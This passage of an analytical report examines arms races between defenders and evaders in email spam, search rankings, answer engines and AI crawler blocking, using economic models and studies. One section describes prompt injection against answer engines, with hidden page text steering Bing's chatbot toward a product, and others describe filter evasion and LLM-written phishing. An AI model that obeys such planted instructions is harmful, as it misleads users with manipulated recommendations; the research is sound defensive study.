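| Raising cost and complexity | Each message costs twice as much | $250 | $260 | −$10 |
| Regulation | Expected penalty of $100 | $250 | $260 | −$10 |
| Abandonment | Something else pays more than $90 | $250 | $160 | $90, but leaving is better |

The expected penalty could be a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine. Real measures can affect more than one term. A law can also change the payoff, for instance by requiring a fee for each copied page.

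The filter still matters in all of these cases. Without it, the spammer would make ten sales without needing the trick, and would earn a profit of $200 with the lower payoff, or $300 with either the doubled sending cost or the expected penalty. Ending the spamming without a filter would require a payoff below $10 per sale, a sending cost more than five times the original, or an expected penalty above $400. So a technical fix that can't end a contest by itself may make it much easier for another measure to do so.

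A $10 loss is also not a very secure deterrent. If the spammer found a way to do the same trick for $45 instead of $60, the operation would again make a profit, of $5.

### A fix can remove most evaders

The example has only one spammer, but real evaders differ in skill, costs and alternatives. Suppose there are 100 spammers like this one, except that the price of an effective trick varies evenly among them from nothing to $1,000. Only the 15 or so who can get it for less than $150 will stay. The filter has driven out about 85% of the spammers, even though every premise still holds for the rest.

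This is a good reason not to treat the existence of a race as proof that the fix has failed. But counting the people who leave can exaggerate what the fix achieved. The 15 who remain are the best at evasion, and if each sends about seven times as many messages as before, the total is back where it started. They may also sell their methods. A trick that costs $1,000 to develop isn't worth it for a spammer who expects to earn $150 from it, but 100 spammers could buy it for $10 each. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* suggests that people who sell services and infrastructure to other criminals probably capture much of the value in cybercrime. Whether a fix keeps most evaders out may therefore depend on how easily the successful ones can share their methods.

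### Whether more investment favors the defender

A race could also end because both sides invest so much that defense wins. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that in several kinds of conflict, increased investment by both sides benefits the attacker at first and the defender later.

One of their models concerns flaws in software. An attacker gains something usable by discovering a flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has *N* flaws, and the two sides separately find *A* and *D* of them at random, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

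*A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*.

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws known only to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort helps the attacker. Eventually the defender has found nearly all of them, and the attacker has little left to exploit.

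Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. The defender must be able to stop an attack at any point it covers fully. With enough investment, it must be able to cover every point. With less investment, there must be gaps the attacker can use. And the attack must achieve something if it gets through at even one point, and fail otherwise.

They doubt that missile defense meets the condition of full coverage, since interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough to surround a ship. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, then on average one missile gets through when ten face ten interceptors, and ten get through when 100 face 100. More investment on both sides therefore helps only the attacker.

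Spam filtering seems closer to missile defense in this respect. In the software model, the number of flaws is fixed, but there is no obvious limit to how a message can be worded, and spammers invent new wordings in response to the filter. If they send twice as many messages and the filter catches the same share, twice as many get through. Other contests over content may have fewer points to defend. For example, a publisher that shows its articles only to paying subscribers can concentrate on logins and accounts instead of judging every visitor to an open website.

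Automation could favor the defender in some of these contests. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that if both sides search for flaws with similar tools, they may find more of the same ones, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about. But not every defender can invest enough to benefit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) contrasts the largest technology companies, which are willing to pay for the best available protection, with organizations that depend on those companies for help but also run their own software, which needs separate investment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats how to give defenders the advantage as an open question, partly because a tool that finds flaws can help either side.

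### What the argument establishes

A technical fix tends to start a race under certain conditions, which have to be checked in each case. Evasion is likely if getting past the fix is still profitable, evaders can change the features it detects for less than the change will earn them, and they can afford to find out whether the change worked. The race is then likely to continue if the defender benefits from responding and others are willing to replace those who quit. If one of these conditions fails, the race may never start, or it may stop, although not always in the defender's favor.

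The premises allow for a steady state as well as escalation. They also don't imply that the fix wasted money, because that depends on how much harm there would have been without it. In 2005 Schneier saw no end to the spam arms race, but he still counted spam among computer security's success stories because he hardly ever had to look at any.

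## Email spam

Spammers and mail providers have adapted to each other since the 1990s, so spam offers one of the longest records for testing the argument. Rao and Reiley's *The Economics of Spam* describes this history as a series of moves and countermoves, and draws on unpublished figures from their colleagues at Yahoo.

### Countermeasures and evasions

Early mail servers forwarded messages for anybody. Spammers used these "open relays" to hide where their mail came from and to make strangers pay for sending it. Administrators closed most of the relays and refused mail from the rest.

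Spammers could also forge return addresses, because the original email protocol doesn't check them. One form of sender authentication lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and receiving servers check each message against the list. This makes it harder to pose as another domain, but a spammer can buy a new domain and publish a valid list for it. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) still found phishing campaigns that used authenticated or plausible senders.

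Filters also examine the text. A Bayesian filter learns from sorted mail how much more often each word occurs in spam than in legitimate messages, and multiplies these ratios:

odds that a message is spam = starting odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ …

Here each *r* is the ratio for one word in the message. Suppose, using invented numbers, that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, that "Viagra" is 50 times as common in spam, and that "cheap" is four times as common. A message with both words gets odds of 200 to 1 that it is spam. If the spammer writes "V1agra" and that spelling wasn't in the filter's training data, the odds fall to 4 to 1. The spammer could instead keep the normal spelling and add ten harmless words, each twice as common in legitimate mail. That divides the original odds by 2¹⁰, which makes them about 5 to 1 that the message is legitimate.

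Filters learned the misspellings, so spammers put their text into images, which word filters couldn't read. Filter makers added software that reads text in images, and spammers responded by distorting the images. Spammers also still add harmless words to their emails. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails containing hidden harmless text, meant to get past both traditional and AI-based filters.

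Providers also let users vote on whether messages were spam. When many people marked a message as spam, the filter could look for the same words and links in other mail. Spammers responded by using many different links to the same sales page and by running software that voted "not spam" from accounts they controlled. In four months of Yahoo data from 2009, 63% of "not spam" votes came from users who had never cast a "spam" vote. Most of these users were probably accounts run by spammers, though some may have been honest people rescuing a misfiled newsletter.

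Spammers need a supply of new accounts to plant. Yahoo received about 2.5 million sign-ups a day in 2011, according to Rao and Reiley. It closed a quarter of the new accounts immediately because of obvious patterns, such as numbered versions of one name, and another quarter within a week because of the mail they sent.

Blocklists, shared lists of internet addresses known to send spam, made it useless for spammers to keep sending from their own servers. They turned to botnets, networks of hijacked computers whose addresses were not yet listed. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich et al., 2008) measured how well one blocklist kept up with a botnet called Storm. Of about 41,000 Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and half of the others were listed within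 an hour and a half. Storm could survive this because it kept recruiting. The researchers estimated that its fake postcard emails, which tricked people into installing its software, could add 3,500 to 8,500 computers a day.

### The break-even rate

A spammer can afford these losses because sending costs so little. In Rao and Reiley's example, $30 pays for 5 million messages and each sale earns the spammer $50. The break-even rate, the lowest success rate at which an activity still covers its cost, is then

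($30 ÷ 5,000,000) ÷ $50 = 0.00000012,

or one sale per 8.3 million messages. Paper advertising needs far better results. Kanich and colleagues put the cost of direct mail at $250 or more per thousand letters. At $250 and the same $50 per sale, an advertiser would need one sale per 200 letters.

Even against a filter that stops 99% of the messages, the spammer would need only one sale for every 83,000 that get through.

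### What Storm's spam actually sold

Kanich and colleagues measured how often spam leads to a sale by infiltrating the Storm botnet. Storm's owners sent orders from a few master servers to hijacked computers called proxies, which passed them to other hijacked computers, called workers, that sent the mail. The researchers infected eight of their own machines to serve as proxies. When orders for pharmacy spam passed through, the researchers' software replaced links to the pharmacy's site with links to a copy they had built. Visitors could fill a cart, but anyone who clicked "Checkout" got an error message. The researchers counted each such click as a sale and never collected names or card numbers.

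The pharmacy experiment ran for 26 days in March and April 2008. The researchers argued that it did no harm, since the Storm botnet would have sent the same messages without them and their shop was safer than the real one.

| Stage | Number | Compared with the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that workers were told to send | 347,590,389 | |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 1 in 4 |
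| Visits to the shop, without automated visitors | 10,522 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 376 |

The 28 shopping carts were worth $2,731.88, and all but one contained "male-enhancement" products.

In a later account of this experiment, Rao and Reiley put the number of messages at 345 million and write that blacklisting stopped three-quarters of them. The original paper also mentions other causes, such as invalid addresses. Rao and Reiley's sales rate of about one in 3 million counts only messages that a mail server accepted. The rate per message sent was one in 12.4 million.

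That difference decides whether the campaign beats Rao and Reiley's break-even rate of one sale per 8.3 million messages sent. One sale per 3 million would be comfortably profitable, but their price of $30 per 5 million messages is for messages sent, not accepted. At that price, Storm's pharmacy messages would have cost about $2,090 and earned 28 × $50 = $1,400, a loss of almost $700. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the loss. With 28 sales, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 9 million and one in 19 million, and even one in 9 million is slightly below break-even. Repeat customers would improve the result, and declined credit cards would make it worse.

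Kanich and colleagues had heard of much higher prices in 2008, just under $80 per million messages. At that price, the campaign would have cost more than $25,000. They concluded that hiring someone to send this spam made sense only if the price fell to a twentieth of that rate.

Yet Storm kept sending it. The researchers thought the botnet's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves, and so paid little more than the wages of two or three good programmers. As evidence, they noted that the pharmacy spam and Storm's own recruiting messages went to almost the same mix of email providers. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet. If the rest did equally well, the pharmacy spam would bring in about $3.5 million a year, of which the spammers might keep half. They warned against applying their sales rate to other spam, but their figures are good evidence against the idea that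 anybody with $30 could make money this way.

Some filters already worked well in the experiment. The researchers added test accounts to Storm's address lists, and about seven in 100,000 of the pharmacy messages sent to the Gmail accounts reached the inbox, compared with about two in 100,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. Many small domains seemed to have no effective protection. This fits Klensin's worry that when some people have good filters, the spam goes to those with bad ones, though the researchers didn't measure how well protected the 28 buyers were.

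### The cost to everyone else

Rao and Reiley estimate that spam costs almost $20 billion a year, compared with the roughly $200 million that spammers and the merchants they advertise take in worldwide. Each dollar of revenue thus costs other people about $100. According to their working paper, car theft is only about a third as wasteful by this measure.

The economist Joshua Gans, who discussed the paper at a conference, explains in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) how the estimate was built. About $14 billion of it is people's time, at five seconds for each unwanted message and $25 an hour. That is 3.5 cents per message, so the $14 billion implies that about 1.1 billion messages a day got past the filters. Roughly another $6.5 billion is spending on technology, a figure Gans calls a guess and that is about equal to the annual revenue of the security company Symantec.

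Most of the estimate depends on the assumption of five seconds. Gans asked around and thought one second was more realistic, which would reduce the cost of people's time to $2.8 billion and the total to about $9 billion. His survey was informal, but so was the original assumption. He also objects that businesses' payments for protection are partly income for security firms, so the real cost of the technology is hard to know.

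It is unclear whose costs the $20 billion covers. In the paper's abstract, it is the cost to American firms and consumers, but in a passage from the paper quoted in the New Statesman, it is the worldwide total. If it covers only American costs, comparing it with worldwide revenue understates the damage.

These problems make the ratio of 100 to 1 unreliable, but even if the true cost were a tenth of the estimate, spam would still cost other people ten times what it brought in for spammers.

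Rao and Reiley also calculate that without private spending on protection, people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of more than $1 trillion. They don't mean this literally, since most people would give up on email first. The $20 billion, by contrast, is what spam cost with the filters working.

### Spam in 2025 and 2026

Rao and Reiley report that spam made up 88% of all email in 2010. Kaspersky (2026), which sells security software, puts the share at 45% in 2025. That is a fall from about seven spam messages per legitimate one to less than one. However, the two figures come from different networks, and growth in legitimate mail would lower the share even if nobody sent less spam. Filters also don't explain the whole fall, because Microsoft and its partners used court orders to shut down Rustock, the largest botnet on record, in 2011.

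Recent counts mostly suggest that the problem is stable or shrinking. The Russian provider Mail blocked more than 12 billion spam and malicious emails in the first half of 2026, 14% fewer than before, according to CNews' *Спама стало меньше, но новых угроз — больше* (2026). The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* from APWG, an industry group that collects reports of phishing, counted 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025.

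Even these counts depend on the filters. APWG recorded 45% fewer spam campaigns in the fourth quarter of 2025 than in the third. But mail systems had begun to stop users from forwarding phishing emails to the group, so some of the decline may only reflect missing reports.

The evidence fits a steady state better than escalation, but it isn't proof, because these figures count messages and attacks rather than spending.

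The kind of spam that is hardest to stop has changed more than the amount of spam. Răileanu and Luca published test results for eleven email security products in the third quarter of 2026. They describe phishing emails with no obvious malicious attachment that link to a website where the danger appears only after several redirects or a check of the visitor's browser. An automatic scanner that follows the link may load only a harmless page. The published results may make filters in general look better than they are, because the makers of about as many other products took the test but chose to keep their results private.

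### Spam written by language models

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) attributes 51% of the spam it studied from April 2025 to language models, compared with 14% of the emails in which someone impersonates a colleague or business partner to obtain a payment. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the company on emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they counted any earlier email that a detector labeled as machine-written as a false alarm and used these errors to estimate how often the detector was wrong.

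This is a clever way to calibrate a detector, but it can't show whether the error rate stayed the same as people's writing changed. The sample also leaves out spam that nobody recognized.

The spammers seem to have used the models mostly for editing. Machine-written messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but they were no more urgent. Spammers had long varied their wording, and the models gave them a better tool for it. Some of the messages were rewordings of one another, which Barracuda takes as a sign that spammers were testing which version got past filters and attracted clicks. Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were improving the quality of their emails rather than changing their strategies.

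Language models can also write a separate email for each recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 7,700 people at a university, as part of the university's anti-phishing training. A program searched the web for each person's email address, summarized what it found and wrote a message based on the summary. On average, 10.0% of recipients clicked on the link, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing emails and 24.2% for emails personalized by humans.

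In Rao and Reiley's example, $30 sends 5 million ordinary messages. Personalization cost about 3 cents per email, so the same $30 would personalize only a thousand. If 10% of those thousand recipients clicked and one visitor in 376 bought something, as in the Storm experiment, a pharmacy spammer would earn about $13. To make a profit at that rate, the spammer would need personalization to cost less than 1.3 cents per email. The purchase rate would probably be lower, since people who click on what looks like a message about their work are probably not looking to buy Viagra.

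In phishing, by contrast, a thousand personalized emails bring 61 more clicks than a thousand generic ones, at about 50 cents per extra click. If one click in a hundred led to a stolen account worth $100, personalization would pay for itself twice over. Both of those figures are invented, because the experiment measured only clicks. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) estimates that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. The cost of researching each victim now limits such attacks less than it once did.

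Defenders can use the same models. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and never mistook a legitimate message for phishing. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that such a filter is safe. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, making no such mistakes would be consistent with an error rate of almost 1%, and few people would accept a filter that lost nearly one in a hundred of their real messages.

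### Which premises hold for spam

Spam strongly supports the premise that filters rely on features an evader can change. Spammers could replace wording, links, accounts and sending addresses, mostly cheaply. Spam also supports the premise that evaders can learn with little effort what gets through. Workers in the Storm botnet reported the result of every delivery attempt to the master servers, with an error code for each failure, so the botnet's owners learned which mail servers refused their messages just by sending spam. The reports didn't show whether an accepted message had ended up in the junk folder.

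Evading spam filters is profitable for fewer people than the volume of spam suggests. The filters did not reduce the $50 commission, but judging by the Storm figures, only someone who already owned a botnet was likely to make a profit. Kanich and colleagues found this encouraging, because a business with such thin margins may not survive another increase in costs. The thin margins also help explain why the banks that handle the payments could later do so much damage to the business.

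Mail providers clearly gain by countering each new way around their filters, but they may not gain as much from ending the arms race. Gans points out that security firms make their living from it, and that the largest providers owe part of their market share to having better filters than smaller rivals. This weakens the case for leaving the whole problem to these companies, though it doesn't mean that any of them is prolonging the race on purpose.

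Users can avoid spam by accepting mail only from people they already know. Gans therefore regards the $8 billion to $20 billion a year as the price of letting strangers write to us, and wonders whether it is worth paying. It almost certainly is for a business that gets its customers by email.

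## Search rankings and answer engines

Unlike a mail filter, which decides whether to deliver a message, a search engine must rank many acceptable pages. First place is valuable because searchers focus on the top results. Search engines cannot directly judge the usefulness of billions of pages, so they rely on proxy signals, which are measurable features that stand in for usefulness. Publishers control many of these features and can often change them without improving their pages.

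### Why every known signal attracts imitation

Early search engines relied heavily on keywords, so publishers stuffed their pages with popular search terms, sometimes in text that readers couldn't see or in a special keywords tag that search engines later ignored. Google's PageRank formula then scored pages by the number and quality of the sites linking to them. People responded by building "link farms", groups of sites that existed only to link to other sites, and by leaving links in comment sections. Schneier and Judith Donath recount this history in *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (2024). They add that publishers padded their articles after hearing a rumor that Google favored pages that held readers longer. This may be one reason so many online recipes begin with pages of reminiscences.

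In posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2021), Paul Haahr, a veteran engineer at Google Search, says that Google at first treated links as evidence of a page's relevance and authority. Once people knew this, they had a reason to create links that only a search engine would use. He expects the same to happen with any signal that optimizers come to understand. He compares the process to evolution, in which "intent doesn't really matter". A publisher who copies the layout of a top-ranked page may not mean to deceive anyone, but practices that bring in visitors still spread.

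Links can become a much weaker sign of quality when poor sites buy them. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 websites are good, and that 80 of the good sites and 20 of the poor ones have many links. A heavily linked site then has an 80% chance of being good. If another 180 poor sites buy many links, that chance falls to about 29%, although none of the good sites has changed.

Haahr thinks gaming a signal does the most damage when the method has little to do with what the signal was meant to indicate. A bought link isn't evidence of a site's reputation. But if a search engine favored fast pages, most publishers would have to speed up their pages to benefit, which would help readers.

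Links were also easy to produce in bulk. *Adversarial Information Retrieval*, an essay from 2007, explains that basic PageRank gives every page a small amount of influence over the ranking of the pages it links to, so anyone can gain influence by creating thousands of pages. Domain names and internet addresses cost money, but spammers could spread that cost over many pages or use free blog hosts. One response, TrustRank, starts from a set of trusted pages and passes trust along their links, so a thousand new pages count for little unless a trusted site links to them. This makes evasion harder, but a spammer may still be able to buy such a link or hack a trusted site to insert one.

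### A model of a signal that sites can game

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out what happens when a search engine and the sites it ranks keep adjusting to each other. Each site has a quality *q* and a gaming ability *g*, which reflects its skill at search optimization or its willingness to do it. The engine sees only a signal that mixes the two. It multiplies the signal by a weight *w* to get the site's score, and sites put more effort into gaming when the weight is higher:

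signal = *q* + *wg*

score = *w* × signal

The engine wants each score to be close to the site's quality. Suppose that *q* and *g* are unrelated, and that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The score then misses the quality by *w*²*g* − (1 − *w*)*q*, and the average squared error is

error = (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴.

The first term is the cost of making too little use of the signal, and the second is the cost of gaming.

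If nobody games the signal, it equals quality, and the best weight is 1. But once sites respond to that weight, the error rises to 1, no lower than if the engine ignored the signal. When the engine refits to the new data, the best weight is 0.5. (In general, it is 1/(1 + *w*²), where *w* is the weight sites responded to.) Sites then have less reason to game the signal, so it becomes more reliable, and refitting would raise the weight again.

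| Weight in use | Error after sites respond | Weight that then looks best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 0.68 (where it settles) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.59 (commitment) | 0.29 | 0.74 |

The swings get smaller until the weight settles at 0.68. Sites still game the signal at that point, and an error of 0.32 remains. Because some sites game the signal more than others, the engine can't distinguish a good site from a mediocre one with a better optimizer. If all sites gamed it equally, every signal would rise by the same amount, and the engine could subtract that amount.

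The engine can do better by committing to a weight of 0.59. Suppose one site has a quality of 1 and never games, while a rival has a quality of 0.35 and a gaming ability of 1. At a weight of 0.68, the rival's signal is 1.03, so it ranks first. At 0.59, the rival games less and its signal falls to 0.94, so the better site ranks first. The engine loses very little by lowering the weight slightly from 0.68, because that weight already makes the best use of the data, and it clearly gains from the reduced gaming.

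Keeping the weight at 0.59 is difficult because the engine's own data would show that 0.74 is better. Switching would reduce the error to 0.26 until sites responded, after which it would rise to 0.37. Restraint also works only for an engine so large that publishers adapt to its choices.

In this example, commitment reduces the error by only about 9%. If the engine used a signal that was half as easy to game, the error would settle at about 0.15 without any commitment. A technical fix that makes faking harder can therefore reduce error more than commitment does, even though it doesn't end the gaming. Frankel and Kartik show that commitment can help far more when better sites tend to be worse at gaming. They also note that the advice can reverse if the engine wants to encourage the behavior that raises the signal, as it might if publishers responded by adding useful material.

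### Publishers competing for rank

Most search engines rank pages by how likely they are to be relevant. Under some assumptions this is the best way to rank a fixed collection of pages, but publishers rewrite their pages in response to rankings. Moshe Tennenholtz, Oren Kurland and their colleagues have used game theory to study the consequences. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) describes a game in which publishers choose which topics to cover, each search concerns one topic, and only the top-ranked publisher gets a reward.

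Suppose a food blogger's page has a lasagna recipe and the only good history of the dish, while a rival's page has just the recipe. Of every 100 searches, 90 are for the recipe and 10 are for the history. A page that covers only one topic is worth 1 to a searcher who wants that topic. The blogger's page is worth 0.9 to either kind of searcher because they have to scroll.

If the engine ranks by relevance alone, the rival comes first in every recipe search, and the blogger wins only the 10 history searches. If the blogger deletes the history, the two pages tie and the blogger wins 45 recipe searches, but nobody can find the history, and the total value to searchers is 90. If the engine instead adds enough randomness to put the blogger's longer page first in 45% of recipe searches, keeping the history wins about 50 searches and deleting it still wins 45, so the blogger keeps it, and the total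 value to searchers is about 95.

Relevance ranking would have produced a total of 99 if the blogger had left the page alone. In game theory, the price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the worst total that self-interested players can settle into. Here it is 99/90, or 1.1.

Tennenholtz and Kurland's *Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems* reports that ranking by relevance is optimal when every page covers one topic and all publishers write equally well about everything, but can be suboptimal when pages mix topics or publishers are better at some topics than others. The analysis assumes that the engine recognizes relevance perfectly and that searchers look only at the top result. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that publishers know the true relevance of every page, but still assumes they know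 how the engine ranks pages.

Real publishers have to infer the ranking formula from the results. To study how they might do this, the researchers held a competition in which students wrote short texts to rank first for given queries. Students who won many rounds earned bonus points toward their course grade. After each round, the students saw the ranking and one another's texts, and they made their own texts more like the previous winners. The researchers' model predicts this, since past winners are the best clue to a hidden formula. The competition was small and involved only text, so it can't show how publishers would combine imitation with other tactics, such as buying links.

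*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports that people also copy winners when competing against AI agents, and that AI agents do the same when competing with each other. *RLRF* (2025) cites evidence that language models can match human publishers in a single round after seeing a few examples, and finds that training them on the ranker's feedback improves their results. Such agents could make it much easier to learn what ranks well. They could also spread mistakes. Kurland and Tennenholtz warn that publishers may copy a top-ranked page's false claims along with its style.

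Tennenholtz and Kurland found that search engines can make rankings less sensitive to small edits by using stronger regularization, a standard way to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. But keeping rankings stable conflicts with adding randomness to encourage variety.

### Manipulating an AI's recommendation

An answer engine retrieves pages, and a language model then reads them and selects what to cite or recommend. Publishers can now try to influence that model too. In 2023 the computer scientist Mark Riedl used hidden text on his website to tell Bing's chatbot to describe him as a time-travel expert, and for a while it did.

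In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) created web pages for fictitious cameras and asked Bing's chatbot to recommend a camera. After they hid instructions to the model in one page, the chatbot recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as a comparable rival. Without the manipulation, it had always recommended both, so the attack worked by making it recommend the rival less often. When the fictitious camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon, the manipulation raised its recommendation rate from 34% to 59%, slightly above the real cameras' 58%.

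The researchers then varied how many of four competing sellers used manipulation. Whatever the others did, an honest seller could get more recommendations by switching to manipulation. But when several sellers did so, all of them got fewer recommendations than if everyone had stayed honest, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several attacks.

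The experiments are strong evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence of how often such attacks would succeed today. The researchers mostly told the engines to search the researchers' own website, so its pages didn't have to compete to be retrieved. Microsoft also acknowledged the problem in 2024 and began adding protections.

In *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, Hu (2025) asks whether sellers who meet repeatedly might restrain themselves. In a simplified example with invented numbers, two sellers share 100 sales per round, and each attack costs the equivalent of two sales. If only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller gets all 100 sales. If both succeed, the answers become so poor that half the customers leave, and each seller gets 25. Once one seller attacks, both attack in every later round. The sellers give all later rounds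 combined twice as much weight as the present one.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Gain now, in sales | Later loss, in sales | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43 | 44.5 | Refrain |
| 50% | 23 | 16.5 | Attack |
| 10% | 3 | 4.5 | Refrain |

A defense that cuts the success rate from 90% to 50% therefore causes the sellers to attack each other when they would otherwise have held back. Attacking is still profitable, but the sellers are much less likely to ruin the market for each other. If the defense cuts the rate to 10%, they hold back again. Hu also describes "futile" defenses, which limit how well attacks can work but leave them just as tempting. The most tempting success rate in the example is 50%, so a cap of 70% would not deter a seller who can choose the strength of an attack.

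This result depends on sellers noticing an attack and punishing it. Hu assumes they can see each other's actions, but acknowledges that real sellers see only rankings, citations and traffic, which would make restraint harder to maintain. In a market with thousands of sellers, few would hold back for fear of retaliation even if attacks succeeded 90% of the time, so a partial defense would have little restraint to weaken. The warning applies best to markets with a few sellers who watch one another closely.

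### Whether ordinary optimization works

Most publishers don't hide instructions in their pages, but they can buy advice on "generative engine optimization", which usually means rewriting or restructuring pages so that answer engines will cite them. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine ways of rewriting text, such as adding statistics or quotations or making the tone more authoritative. It applied each to six collections of documents, from shopping listings to news, and measured whether a language model cited the rewritten document earlier.

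Only three of the 54 combinations produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best result came from putting a summary written for language models at the top of a shopping listing, which moved the product up by about a third of a place on average. By comparison, an unchanged listing rose 2.8 places when it was moved to the top of the list the model read. The gains from rewriting shrank as more sellers adopted the same method, and approached zero when all of them did, because ten products can't all move up the same list.

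These were laboratory tests with older models and fixed sets of documents. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, studied live engines. Over 90 days, they sent commercial questions about home internet service and business software to versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 158,099 answers.

Popular advice on getting cited appeared to work only in comparisons across websites. In the home internet data, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18% more citations than pages without one across websites, but about 3% fewer within the same website. The 3% difference is small enough to be chance. The most-cited quarter of websites were more popular for other reasons, and they also had these blocks on 43% of their pages, against 23% for the least-cited quarter. A publisher who copied them, as the students copied winning texts, would probably have gained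 nothing by adding the block. Author information, summary boxes and structured data (labels that help software read a page) had no significant effect within websites either.

ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had found. Which pages the search found explained 32% of the variation in citations among pages of the same website, whereas the measured properties of the pages explained 2.8%. Still, pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to the questions people asked had 15.5% more citations. That may reward publishers for answering real questions, but it could also encourage a new form of keyword stuffing, in which publishers repeat whole questions instead of single words.

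Publishers may struggle to learn how to get cited consistently, because ChatGPT writes new searches for each answer and the pages it tends to cite change over time. Chen and Koudas compared citations to pages of the same website in different two-week periods. Periods two weeks apart shared 40% of their variation, but periods ten weeks apart shared only 14%. A trick may therefore stop working before it has earned back what the publisher spent on it.

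A brand's fame is harder to fake than a page's structure. In 46% of the cases in which ChatGPT named a brand, no page supported the mention, and controlled experiments showed that brand names changed ChatGPT's ranking of products with identical facts. A small site can't easily add itself to what a model has learned, which limits manipulation but also favors established companies whether or not their products are better.

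Chen and Koudas tested small, inexpensive models through developer interfaces, so the consumer versions may behave differently. Their comparisons within websites also show associations and don't prove that changing a page would change its citations. Still, both studies suggest that much of the advice now on sale is ineffective. They don't show that manipulation in general is ineffective, since neither tested hidden instructions like those Nestaas and colleagues used.

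### Google's spam policies

In March 2024, Google announced policies against three practices that exploit proxy signals. Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address for the ranking it has earned, for example to put casino content on a former elementary school's site. Scaled content abuse means producing large numbers of unoriginal pages mainly to manipulate rankings. The third practice is letting outsiders use a publisher's site for its reputation, as when a medical site hosts an advertiser's page about the best casinos.

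On 15 May 2026, Google made clear that its spam policies also apply to AI-generated answers in its search results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) explains that this extended existing rules without adding new ones. A site that breaks the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.

Google defines several of these offenses by their purpose. It forbids mass-produced content "no matter how it's created", so using AI isn't an offense in itself, and it allows paid links if publishers mark them with a tag such as nofollow. This is sensible, but Google's automated systems can't observe a publisher's purpose and have to use features of the page or site as proxies. Human reviewers can look more closely, but only at a small part of the web. The threat of a penalty also deters publishers with something to lose much more than those who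 can abandon a site and start another.

Independent figures on web spam are old. The 2007 essay cites one study that classified 13.8% of English-language pages as spam and another that found spam rates as high as 20% among the blogs in popular blog search engines. Those blogs had already passed the engines' filters, so the second figure is closer to what searchers saw. Both figures predate Google's recent policies, so they can't show whether those policies have improved its results.

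Google now applies its policy on borrowed reputation differently in the European Economic Area. Elsewhere, it may penalize a casino page on a medical site after a human review. In the EEA, it may instead rank the page separately from the rest of the site, on its own merits. If Google does this reliably, the casino gains nothing from the medical site's reputation and has no reason to pay for it.

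## Publishers against AI crawlers

Since 2023, publishers who want to stop AI companies from copying their pages have tried a series of measures, and some crawler operators have found a way around each one. Unlike most spammers, many of these operators are well-known companies, and publishers depend on some of them for readers.

### Asking in robots.txt and refusing by name

After OpenAI announced the name of its training crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, news publishers first tried to keep it out by listing it in robots.txt, a file of rules that crawlers follow voluntarily. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) used archived copies of these files to track the change. It found that about 75% of 30 large news sites disallowed an OpenAI crawler at some point. The share was below 60% among the 500 largest news sites and below 10% among the largest retailers,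 which have less to fear from a chatbot that describes their products.

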